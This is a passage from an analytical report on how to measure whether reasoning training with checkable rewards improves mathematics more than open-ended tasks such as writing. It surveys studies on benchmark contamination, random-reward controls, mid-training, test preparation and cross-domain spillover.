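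If mathematics was already improving faster than other domains before reasoning training, that would be consistent with the wider claim that checkability drives progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the developers of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 chose their pretraining data partly by testing different mixtures and comparing benchmark scores. This comparison is easiest when a program can mark the benchmark, so checkability may have helped mathematics through the choice of data before it helped through rewards. Subtracting the earlier trend is right for estimating the effect of reasoning training, but it may remove part of the effect of checkability.

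### Trend lines for many models

Epoch AI has also compared reasoning and non-reasoning models over time. On Mock AIME, non-reasoning models improved fairly slowly, and reasoning models scored far above them. On GeoBench and Lech Mazur's writing benchmark, reasoning models barely exceeded the trend for non-reasoning models.

This comparison doesn't depend on guessing which model o1 or o3 came from. Earlier progress on Mock AIME was slow, so an older trend probably doesn't explain most of the jump, although progress can be hard to see when scores are near zero. The contrast with the other two benchmarks is less persuasive, because Epoch AI chose them as examples of little improvement.

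The non-reasoning line is also an imperfect estimate of what would have happened without reasoning training. Some recent chat models have probably learned from reasoning models' outputs, which raises the line and makes the jump look too small. But if laboratories gave their best base models and most of their effort to reasoning models, ordinary chat models improved less than they otherwise would have, which makes the jump look too large.

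### The faster index

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best models' scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and with AI labs' greater focus on reinforcement learning.

The same rise in an index can come from different changes in the domains it covers. Suppose an index averages a mathematics score and a writing score, both rising by 8 points a year. The index would speed up to 15 points a year if mathematics sped up to 22 and writing stayed at 8, or if both sped up to 15. The first case would strongly support the claim that checkable tasks gained more, and the second would count against it. Telling them apart requires a separate trend for each domain, and an index built mostly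 from tests with answer keys contains little data on writing.

The date is also a problem, because April 2024 is five months before o1-preview, so no public reasoning model could have started the faster growth. Better pretraining data or larger models may have started it, and reasoning training may have sustained it. Or the change may have come later, and the method dated it too early because only a few models set the record in any year. Epoch AI warns that the index is highly uncertain for the early period, especially before 2023, and an error in the early slope would affect both the estimated size and date of the change.

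A second measure matches the timing of o1's release better. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a task can be before a model usually fails at it, measured by the time a skilled person needs. According to Epoch AI, growth in this "time horizon" sped up by 40% in October 2024, a month after o1-preview was released. Like the index, it gives one figure per model, so it doesn't show which domains gained.

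### Mid-training

Labs also changed what models learn before reinforcement learning. Many now end pretraining with mid-training, where the model still predicts the next token but on selected data, often rich in mathematics, code and worked solutions. This may do little for letters, so extra mid-training in the later model could inflate β.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, measured how much mid-training can matter. They first gave two base models of the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems. Qwen improved substantially on tests ranging from simple to difficult. Llama barely improved, and its GSM8K score fell. Llama tended to fill in the answer box immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

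They then continued Llama's pretraining in two stages. The first used 200 billion tokens, of which 72.5% came from mathematical web pages and most of the rest from code, worked questions and general web text. The second used 20 billion tokens in one of three mixtures. In the "long" mixture, 30% of the data consisted of long worked solutions. These are the scores before any reinforcement learning:

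| Test | Original Llama 3B | After first stage | After "long" second stage | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 30.5 | 56.0 | 56.1 | **+25.6** |
| MATH-500 | 7.4 | 22.4 | 25.8 | **+18.4** |
| MMLU, science and mathematics subjects | 38.6 | 46.3 | 48.1 | **+9.5** |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH. Scores on the two mathematics tests rose by 22 points on average, about 12 more than on the MMLU subjects, even though no program had rewarded answers during training. Wang and colleagues did not test writing, where the gap with mathematics might have been even larger.

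After the same reinforcement learning, the "long" version of Llama performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. The rewards and problems had not changed, so the earlier failure came from what Llama had learned beforehand. The model still needed reinforcement learning to reach that level, so mid-training doesn't explain the whole improvement. Some of the long solutions also came from reasoning models, which made the mid-training partly indirect reasoning training.

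Mid-training can also have an effect that doesn't appear in the base model's score. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues saved copies of Llama after 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens of mathematical text. The 70- and 100-billion-token copies scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token copy did better afterward. A researcher who assumed that equal base scores meant equal pretraining would have credited the difference to the rewards.

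### Models with a known history

Companies rarely publish enough about their pretraining data to settle such questions. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on data they had generated. The models had only 100 million parameters and were trained only on arithmetic word problems. A program created each problem from a chain of operations and a setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They could therefore control exactly how many operations the problems had, and which settings they used, at each stage of training. They counted a response as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

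In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then made the model more reliable on problems of these lengths, but did not help it solve any that it could not already solve at least once in 128 attempts. It did help the model solve more of the longer problems, raising the success rate within 128 attempts by up to 42%, provided that reinforcement learning used problems just beyond the pretraining range (11 to 14 operations).

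The second experiment varied how often pretraining included a rare setting, shown only in the simplest problems. When the setting made up none or 0.1% of the data, later reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to it. At 1%, reinforcement learning succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. No outsider would notice such a small change in a commercial model's pretraining data, but here it determined whether reinforcement learning worked.

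The third experiment compared training plans that used the same amount of compute. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Problems just beyond the pretraining range benefited most from a lot of mid-training and a little reinforcement learning, while the hardest ones needed more reinforcement learning.

We can't determine from such small models and artificial problems what share of o1's or R1's gains came from pretraining. But these experiments do show that the effects of pretraining and reasoning training need not be additive. If rewards work only after suitable pretraining, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between the two, and the same reasoning training could produce a large β for one developer and a small one for another.

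### Test problems in the training data

Pretraining can also raise scores if its data includes the test problems, which researchers call contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. A model that has never seen a problem should rarely produce the remaining words exactly. The table gives the percentage of problems each model completed word for word.

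| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 |

Qwen correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen's completion rate fell to zero on the newest tests. Together, these results are strong evidence that its pretraining data contained many of the MATH-500 problems. Wu and colleagues found similar signs in Qwen3, so its high scores on AIME 2024 also deserve some caution.

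A base model and the reasoning model built on it have been exposed to the same test problems, but subtracting one score from the other cancels the effect of contamination only if both models reproduce memorized answers equally well. A base model may have memorized an answer but fail to give it reliably or in the right form, and reinforcement learning can correct that. The gain would then look like progress in mathematics. Letter writing offers much less opportunity for this, because a request for a letter has no fixed answer to memorize.

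### Random and wrong rewards

A drug trial includes a placebo to find out how much of the improvement comes from the drug itself. For RLVR, a comparable control keeps everything the same except the connection between the reward and the right answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran such controls on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
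|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

The wrong answers were the ones the model had given most often when it got a problem wrong. Rewarding them worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers. If random rewards serve as the placebo, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained on MATH-500 depended on the checking program being right.

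Unlike Qwen, Llama and OLMo (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) stayed roughly the same or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards. The OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards. Subtracting the placebo would remove little or none of OLMo's gain, so the Qwen result does not show that checking programs are useless in general.

The way Qwen solves problems may help explain the difference. Before training, it wrote Python code in about 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those responses right, but only 28.0% of the others. After training with random or wrong rewards, it wrote code at least about 90% of the time. Shao and colleagues took this as a sign that the training brought out a habit from pretraining.

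Using code more often cannot explain the whole gain if accuracy with and without code stays fixed. Raising the share of responses that use code from 65% to 90% would raise the score from 49.4 to 57.6, and using code every time would raise it to 60.9. After training with random rewards, the model scored 70.8. So it must also have become more accurate when using code, when not using it, or both, or better at giving its answers in the expected form.

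### How noise can raise a score

In the 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of training with coin-toss rewards to clipping, a feature of the training algorithm that limits how far each update can change a token's probability.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a limit of 20% in either direction. When rewards are random, their direct effects cancel on average, but the limits still push a token's probability back up if it has fallen too far and back down if it has risen too far. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two pushes roughly balance. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the upward push remains, so tokens that were already likely become more likely.

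This explains why random rewards help only some models. They strengthen the approach a model already uses most, which raises its score only if that approach is a good one.

### Memory, format or skill?

Researchers disagree about what the random rewards strengthened in Qwen. Wu and colleagues think it was mainly memorized answers. To test this, they generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which Qwen could not have seen. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards. Random and wrong rewards brought at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the 10-step problems. Rewarding every answer except the correct one quickly ruined the model's performance.

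This is good evidence that accurate rewards matter when a model can't rely on memory. It is weaker evidence that memory explains the results on MATH-500, because the new problems also differ in other ways. They require long decimal calculations instead of a clever approach. Exact answers were also so hard to get that Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for close ones, while the original experiments used all-or-nothing rewards.

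A simpler explanation is that the untrained model's reported score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported a much lower starting score than the model's developer or standard independent tests did. Better prompts and settings, or a better program for extracting the answer from the model's output, could have produced some of the gain without training. In a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly.

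Shao and colleagues themselves found evidence for this. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4%. If that figure means percentage points, as their other gains do, the prompt raised the score nearly as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. Neither gain seems to be an improvement in mathematical ability.

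Two later papers defend different explanations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability across possible next tokens. It also argues that the problems it used for training were probably not in Qwen's pretraining data, because none of the datasets they came from appear among the model's listed sources. This makes it less likely that Qwen had memorized the training problems, but it could still have memorized the test problems.

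*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours memory as the explanation and identifies parts of the network that appear to switch the model towards stored answers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model may have learned to solve some of these questions, so this choice assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

All these explanations mean the checking program deserves less credit for Qwen's gains on older mathematics tests. They may not apply to R1, because DeepSeek used a different base model and trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, while Shao and colleagues trained for 300 and limited their conclusions to the scale of open-source projects. DeepSeek has not published a control run with random rewards, so there is no figure to subtract from R1's gains. Where such a control exists, β should use the gain with correct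 rewards minus the gain with random ones, since that difference is the effect of accurate checking.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Contamination is the most extreme way to prepare a model for a test. A developer can also train the model on similar problems, or on questions in the same format, without including any from the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task" and do not consider it cheating, but it makes comparisons unfair when some models have had more of it than others.

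They address this by giving every model the same extra training before testing. For MMLU, they fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples. To check the method, they first gave this kind of training to only some of the older models, then tested whether further training for all the models would remove the advantage.

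| Comparison at equal pretraining compute | MMLU | GSM8K | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 | **12** |
| The same lead after equal preparation | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0** |
| Lead of specially prepared older models over unprepared ones | 8.6 | 22.3 | **14** |
| The same lead after preparing both groups | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0** |

The third row is a reason for caution in estimating β, because fine-tuning on ordinary worked examples, with no reinforcement learning, raised arithmetic scores 14 points more than general knowledge scores. The older trend from the start of this section disappears in the second row, which suggests newer models were ahead because their developers had prepared them better for these tests.

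*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method by giving 61 models identical fine-tuning for each of 24 benchmarks. Different benchmarks then ranked the models within a family in almost the same order, and a single underlying factor accounted for nearly all the variation in scores. If this held for reasoning models too, much of a model's apparent advantage in one domain would come from differences in preparation.

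Applying the remedy to reasoning models takes some care, because practice on competition problems is a large part of reasoning training. If a researcher trains the earlier model on hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples to make the comparison fair, that model also gets some of the training whose effect is being measured. The remaining difference would show whether reasoning training adds anything beyond ordinary practice, which is a narrower question. The method works better for testing whether pretraining prepared two base models differently. It also requires access to the models' parameters, which rules out GPT-4o and o1. For writing, it would need a set of training examples as suitable as those for mathematics, which may be hard to agree on.

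### Tests newer than the models

The most direct protection against contamination is to use problems written after both models' training data ends. In *Spurious Rewards*, random and wrong rewards produced two thirds as much gain as correct rewards on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which came after the training data of every model in the experiments, they changed scores by only −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

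To be new to both models in a pair, a test must be more recent than the later model's training data. AIME 2025 was new to Qwen2.5, but the Qwen models of July 2025 came out months after the competition and could have been trained on its problems. Randomly generated problems avoid this difficulty because they can be created fresh for every comparison, but they cover a much narrower range of mathematics than a competition does.

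Using new problems also doesn't remove the advantage of test preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked at two tests, one of school science and one of common sense. Newer models had no clear lead when scored by the probability they assigned to each possible answer, but they pulled ahead when the same questions came with lettered options, as in MMLU. The content was the same, so the newer models had probably become better at the format. A model that has practised on thousands of old competition problems will have a similar advantage on this year's competition, even if it has seen none of the questions.

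## Training experiments that start from the same model

Most of the problems described so far arise because researchers have to compare models that companies built for other purposes. A better option, for researchers who can train models, is to make several copies of one model and train each copy differently. The copies share their pretraining and any memorized test problems, so a difference between them must come from the new training, the way they were tested, or chance.

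Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters. Every run used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, the same settings and 5,000 prompts, and took about three hours on eight graphics processors. Only the prompts and the reward varied. The prompts came from one of three pools:

- "Math" contains competition problems from the training half of MATH.
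- "Web" contains questions from many subjects, mostly science and engineering, each with a reference answer.
- "Chat" contains open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Only 4.4% of them concern mathematics or statistics.

The reward came from either a checker ("RLVR" in the table) or a reward model ("RM"), which was never given a reference answer. HumanEval consists of short Python problems, and the AIME column averages scores on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams. An older Qwen model judged the responses on the two open-ended tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

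| Model | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math-RLVR | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math-RM | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web-RLVR | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web-RM | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat-RM | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

### Two comparisons with opposite results

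Math-RLVR, the copy of the base model trained on mathematics with a checker, scored 8.2 points higher than the base model on MATH-500 and 37.7 points higher on Arena-Hard, a contrast of about −30. The gain on Arena-Hard was also larger in log-odds (1.60 against 0.45) and in the share of errors removed (51% against 29%). At face value, this refutes the claim that reasoning training helps most where answers can be checked, since practice at competition mathematics improved conversation far more than it improved mathematics.

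Comparing Math-RLVR with Chat-RM gives the opposite result. Their MATH-500 scores are nearly equal, at 79.8 and 79.2, but Math-RLVR scores 15.2 points lower on Arena-Hard. The double subtraction is 0.6 − (−15.2), or about +16. Relative to chat training, mathematics training therefore favoured the verifiable test, but almost entirely because it did less for conversation.

The comparisons disagree because the base model gave so few usable responses to open-ended requests. About a quarter of its Arena-Hard responses hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% for Math-RLVR and 1.4% for Chat-RM. Any training that gets the model to finish its responses will therefore raise its score a great deal. Both trained copies had this benefit, so subtracting one's score from the other's removes most of it.

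Results from two other starting models support this explanation. Yin and colleagues repeated some of the runs with Qwen3-8B-Base, which is twice as large, and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta already trained for chat.

| Starting model | Math-RLVR minus start, MATH-500 | Math-RLVR minus start, Arena-Hard | Math-RLVR minus Chat-RM, MATH-500 | Math-RLVR minus Chat-RM, Arena-Hard |
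|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +8.2 | +37.7 | +0.6 | −15.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | +14.0 | +23.4 | +1.4 | −16.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +3.2 | +1.2 | −0.4 | −18.7 |

Training on mathematics raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's Arena-Hard score by only 1.2 points, compared with 37.7 for Qwen, while the gap between the two trained copies stayed between 15 and 19 points. Llama already gave usable responses before this training, so its smaller gain is what one would expect if most of Qwen's 37.7 points came from learning to give a proper response. However, the two models also differ in other ways.

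Scores for code have the same weakness. Qwen3-8B-Base first scored 9.8 on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The researchers then noticed that many of its programs contained the codes for line breaks instead of actual line breaks. Converting them raised the score to 43.1 without any training.

Chat-RM is the comparison group, as Pennsylvania was in the minimum-wage study, but Chat-RM was given chat training, while Pennsylvania kept its old wage. The 15.2 points therefore measure how much better chat training was for conversation than mathematics training, and they don't mean that mathematics training made conversation worse.

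### Prompts and rewards

Math-RLVR and Chat-RM differ in both their prompts and their reward. Arranging the Arena-Hard scores of the 4-billion-parameter copies by both helps to separate the two influences:

| Prompts | Checker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| Web | 65.9 | 73.7 |
| Chat | – | 79.4 |

Replacing the checker with the reward model added only 1.6 points with mathematics prompts but 7.8 with web questions. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward matters more when responses can differ in ways besides the final answer, which web questions allow more than competition problems do.

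The four scores in the first two rows also allow a small difference-in-differences comparison. Compared with Math-RLVR, changing only the prompts added 1.7 points, changing only the reward added 1.6, and changing both added 9.5. About 6 of those 9.5 points therefore required the new prompts and the new reward together.

The last row has an empty cell because chat prompts, such as a teacher's request for help with a science project, have no reference answers for a program to compare responses with. Without that score, it's unclear how much of the 15.2-point gap between Math-RLVR and Chat-RM is due to the reward. If the reward is changed first, going through Math-RM, it accounts for 1.6 points and the prompts for 13.6. But if chat responses could be checked and the resulting model scored 66, about the same as Web-RLVR, then changing the prompts first would account for about 2 points and changing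 the reward for about 13.

More checkable data does not appear to be a substitute. General-Reasoner-4B was also trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, with a checker and 46 times as many web questions, but it scored 65.0 on Arena-Hard, slightly below Web-RLVR.

### How far to trust the result

Chance is unlikely to explain the 15.2-point gap on Arena-Hard. Yin and colleagues trained one configuration twice with different random seeds, and the two copies differed by only 0.4 points on that benchmark. Two runs are too few to estimate the variation well, but the gap is far larger than that difference. The 0.6-point gap on MATH-500 could easily be chance, since the two copies differed by 2.0 points on it. Math-RLVR's 2.6-point lead over Chat-RM on AIME is less certain than the Arena-Hard gap, because Chat-RM led by 2.2 points on AIME in the runs with 8 billion parameters.

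The size of Chat-RM's lead over Math-RLVR in conversation depends on the judge. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same responses, the lead fell from 15.2 points to 7.7 on Arena-Hard and from 31.3 to 13.0 on AlpacaEval. The Arena-Hard lead also falls by more than half in log-odds, so lower scores overall do not explain the change. Adjusting the original judge's verdicts for length and formatting made little difference, leaving Chat-RM 14.2 points ahead. But no people judged the responses, and a reward model and a model judge may both give high scores to qualities that human readers don't value.

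Longer responses do not explain the gains in mathematics. The base model's median response on MATH-500 was 466 tokens long, and the trained copies' medians ranged from 433 to 557.

The tie on MATH-500 is weaker evidence than it looks. Random rewards had raised an earlier Qwen model's score on the same test by 21 points, so almost any reward may bring out mathematics these models had already learned. Yin and colleagues partly address this concern by sorting the errors. Only 1.8% of the base model's responses had sound reasoning but a badly formatted answer, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%. However, they counted endless repetition and unfinished responses as reasoning errors, so some of that drop may come from the model learning to end its responses.

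The models were also small, and their training was short. The largest had 8 billion parameters, responses during training could not exceed 3,072 tokens, and there was no thinking mode. Each run lasted 60 steps, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400. Chat-RM may match Math-RLVR in mathematics after three hours of training but fall far behind after three weeks.

### Long thinking with a reward model

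Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested whether thinking before answering helps with open-ended requests. They used the base and chat-trained ("Instruct") versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on about 6,000 responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, each preceded by a written plan, and another copy on the same responses without the plans. Both copies then went through the same reinforcement learning on about 7,500 requests from real users. A reward model scored the response but not the thinking.

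The paired models differ only in whether they think before answering. The table shows the gain from thinking after reinforcement learning with the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. The chat column averages scores on WildBench, AlpacaEval and a newer version of Arena-Hard.

| Starting model | Chat average, without and with thinking | Gain | MATH-500, without and with thinking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
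| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1, 35.4 | **+3.3** | 18.8, 19.4 | **+0.6** |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0, 34.7 | **+3.7** | 65.0, 64.4 | **−0.6** |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8, 44.0 | **+8.2** | 50.6, 45.2 | **−5.4** |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8, 39.2 | **+7.4** | 65.8, 65.0 | **−0.8** |

Bhaskar and colleagues report a gain of 3 to 7 points on the chat benchmarks across their experiments. WildBench scores range from −100 to 100, so a given improvement there counts twice as much in the average as it would on a scale from 0 to 100.

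The reverse happened with Qwen3-32B, where thinking added 50 points on AIME and 1 on ArenaHard. Alibaba had developed that model's long thinking mainly on mathematics and code with a checker. Bhaskar and colleagues trained theirs on everyday requests with a reward model, and thinking helped with those. The structure of a task may limit how much thinking can help, but what the developer rewarded evidently matters too. Their model's thinking was also short, averaging about 260 tokens, while hard mathematics problems often need thousands.

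Prompting a model to plan did not have the same effect as training it to. When the researchers prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, to think before responding, its AlpacaEval score fell from 42.0 to 21.8. The benefit therefore came from training the model to plan well. Model judges produced all these scores, but the researchers also ranked responses to 50 requests themselves without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B to its twin 62% of the time. With 50 requests, the 95% interval is about 48% to 74%, so this only weakly supports the model judges' results.

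Models that other teams had trained on mathematics did poorly at conversation. On the three chat benchmarks and a creative-writing test, they averaged between 8 and 37, while the four thinking models in the table averaged between 42 and 54. One of the mathematics models, SimpleRL-Zoo, started from Qwen2.5-7B and scored 25.5. The base model scored about −5, and a copy that went straight from the base model to chat training with thinking scored 35. As with Math-RLVR, how much mathematics training appears to help conversation depends on which model it is compared with.

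Most of those mathematics models also differ from the chat models in their data and training methods. A smaller experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues removes some of these differences. They trained copies of the fine-tuned thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B for 120 steps on mathematics with a checker, on chat with a reward model, or on an equal mixture of the two.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | WildBench |
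|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Mathematics, checker | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Mixture | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |

Each treatment helped in its own domain and did almost nothing in the other. The mathematics run gained 5.9 points in mathematics and lost 1.2 on AlpacaEval, the open-ended test. That difference of about +7 fits the claim that training helps most where answers can be checked. The chat run gained 0.6 points in mathematics and 22.6 on AlpacaEval, a difference of −22. Taken alone, the chat run would suggest that reinforcement learning favours tasks that no program can check.

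Chat training barely raised this model's mathematics score, although it had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's by 7.6 points. This may be partly because Qwen models are unusually easy to improve on MATH-500. The result also differed in the experiment's matching version without thinking, where chat training added 5.8 points on MATH-500 and mathematics training added 8.5.

### Spillover and the direction of the error

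As the invented scores at the start of the report showed, spillover between domains can make the contrast too small or too large. When nothing else has changed between the two models,

contrast = gain in the trained domain − spillover to the comparison domain

Comparing two commercial models can't show how much of the change in a comparison domain is spillover from training in other domains. Researchers can see this spillover by training a copy of a model on a single domain and testing it on the others.

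Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code or logic puzzles, always with a checker. These are the changes in average score from the base model:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | **+25.0** | −3.2 | +13.4 |
| Code | −3.3 | **+6.5** | +13.5 |
| Puzzles | +7.0 | +3.9 | **+52.9** |

Suppose a researcher knows that the developer trained the first copy only on mathematics, where it gained 25.0 points. If the researcher uses puzzles as the untreated domain, the contrast is 25.0 − 13.4 = 11.6, which is too low by the 13.4 points that mathematics training added to the puzzle score. With code as the untreated domain, the contrast is 25.0 − (−3.2) = 28.2, which is too high because the same training lowered the code score by 3.2 points.

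Some of this spillover probably comes from the model learning to give answers in the expected form. The base model scored 0.3% on one of the two puzzle tests, and training on code alone raised that to 31%, which is hard to explain by better logic. When Li and colleagues started from the chat-trained version of the model, mathematics training raised puzzle scores by 4.9 points, compared with 13.4 for the base model. Code scores fell by 5.4 points, but they are sensitive to prompt layout. One copy trained on puzzles scored 3.0, 51.8 or 64.4 on MBPP depending only on the template around the question.

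The 25-point gain in mathematics is an average of three tests, and most of it comes from CountDown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The training data included the same game, and the model's score on it rose from 1 to 54. Scores on MATH-500 and AIME rose by an average of 11 points. Without CountDown, the gain in mathematics is slightly smaller than the gain in puzzles.

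### Practice or imitation

The training method can affect spillover more than the gain in mathematics. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning with a checker, and the other by imitating a larger model's correct solutions, which included long written reasoning. The table gives the average gains on three groups of four tests, calculated from the individual scores.

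| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning | Mathematics minus non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +26.2 | +20.8 | +7.6 | **19** |
| Imitation | +22.1 | +15.2 | −24.5 | **47** |

The copy that imitated solutions gained less in mathematics than the other copy, but its contrast is two and a half times as large because its scores on the non-reasoning tests fell sharply. A researcher who treated the contrast as the benefit to mathematics would therefore choose the method that improved mathematics less. This matters when comparing real pairs of models because many developers train smaller reasoning models by imitation alone.

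Individual tests strongly affect these averages too. A single planning test accounts for about two thirds of the 20.8 points in the "other reasoning" column. The base model scored 10.7 on it and the reinforcement learning copy scored 65.4. Among the non-reasoning tests, the imitating copy scored 1.7% on questions about a conversation and 2.3% on a test about made-up claims. Scores that low suggest that, apart from any real loss of ability, the marking program often failed to find an answer in the long reasoning. The non-reasoning group includes no writing tests. Its tests cover things like common sense and following instructions, and all have answers that can be marked.

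Huan and colleagues also audited more than 20 published reasoning models and found the same pattern: models trained by reinforcement learning kept their other skills better than those trained by imitation. They measured spillover by dividing the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. For the copy they trained by reinforcement learning, the ratio for non-reasoning tests was 29%. But this measure gives very heavy weight to tests where scores start near zero, and nearly nine tenths of the 29% came from the conversation questions, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, an increase of 182%.

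### Which domains benefit from others

Cheng, Hao and colleagues ran the widest set of single-domain experiments in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). They built a collection of problems called Guru and trained separate copies of two Qwen2.5 base models on 3,000 examples from each of six domains. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they were trained on other domains. They improved little at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do and answering questions about tables without training in that specific domain.

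Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining had covered mathematics, code and science heavily, so almost any practice at reasoning brought those skills out. If so, part of a reasoning model's gain in mathematics may not depend on mathematics rewards. Spillover would also help these three subjects more than others. For a model trained on mathematics, logic puzzles would then be a fairly good comparison group, but science would not, because it would improve too. This conflicts with the large puzzle gains that Li and colleagues found, although much of those gains may have come from the form of the answers. Cheng and colleagues also kept the checkpoint from each run with the best average over all their tests, which favours checkpoints where spillover happened to be helpful.

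Even with the same training domain and checker, the difficulty of the problems changed how training affected performance in other domains. Training mostly on hard mathematics problems, rather than the full range, gave a higscore on AIME 2024 (21.7 versus 15.8) but a lower score on the coding test HumanEval (73.1 versus 82.3). Scores on harder code problems barely changed.

The paper also found that as training went on, responses grew longer in mathematics and science but shorter in code, logic and table questions. Training with a checker therefore does not always lead a model to write more, which bears on whether longer thinking explains the gains.

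### Spillover to conversation

None of these three studies tested letters or stories, so the best evidence on spillover to open-ended work comes from a further experiment by Yin and colleagues. They took the finished Chat-RM and trained it on mathematics with a checker. The same mathematics training had very different effects on a base model and on a model with chat training:

| Mathematics training applied to | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
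|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +8.2 | +25.6 | +37.7 |
| Chat-RM | +1.2 | −9.0 | +0.8 |

The second row is closer to what a company does when it turns a chat model into a reasoning model. Here the large benefit to conversation disappears. With Arena-Hard as the open-ended test, the contrast between the domains is only 0.4. With AlpacaEval it is 10.2, nearly all of it because conversation scores fell. Neither contrast is evidence that the checker helped much with mathematics, where the gain of 1.2 points is smaller than the difference between two runs with different seeds.

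Together with the Llama results, this suggests that mathematics training has little helpful spillover to conversation once a model has had chat training. When the starting model has had chat training, spillover is more likely to make the contrast too large than too small. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a few short runs, and much longer training on hard problems could teach planning skills that also help with essays.

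### Checkability or a good reward

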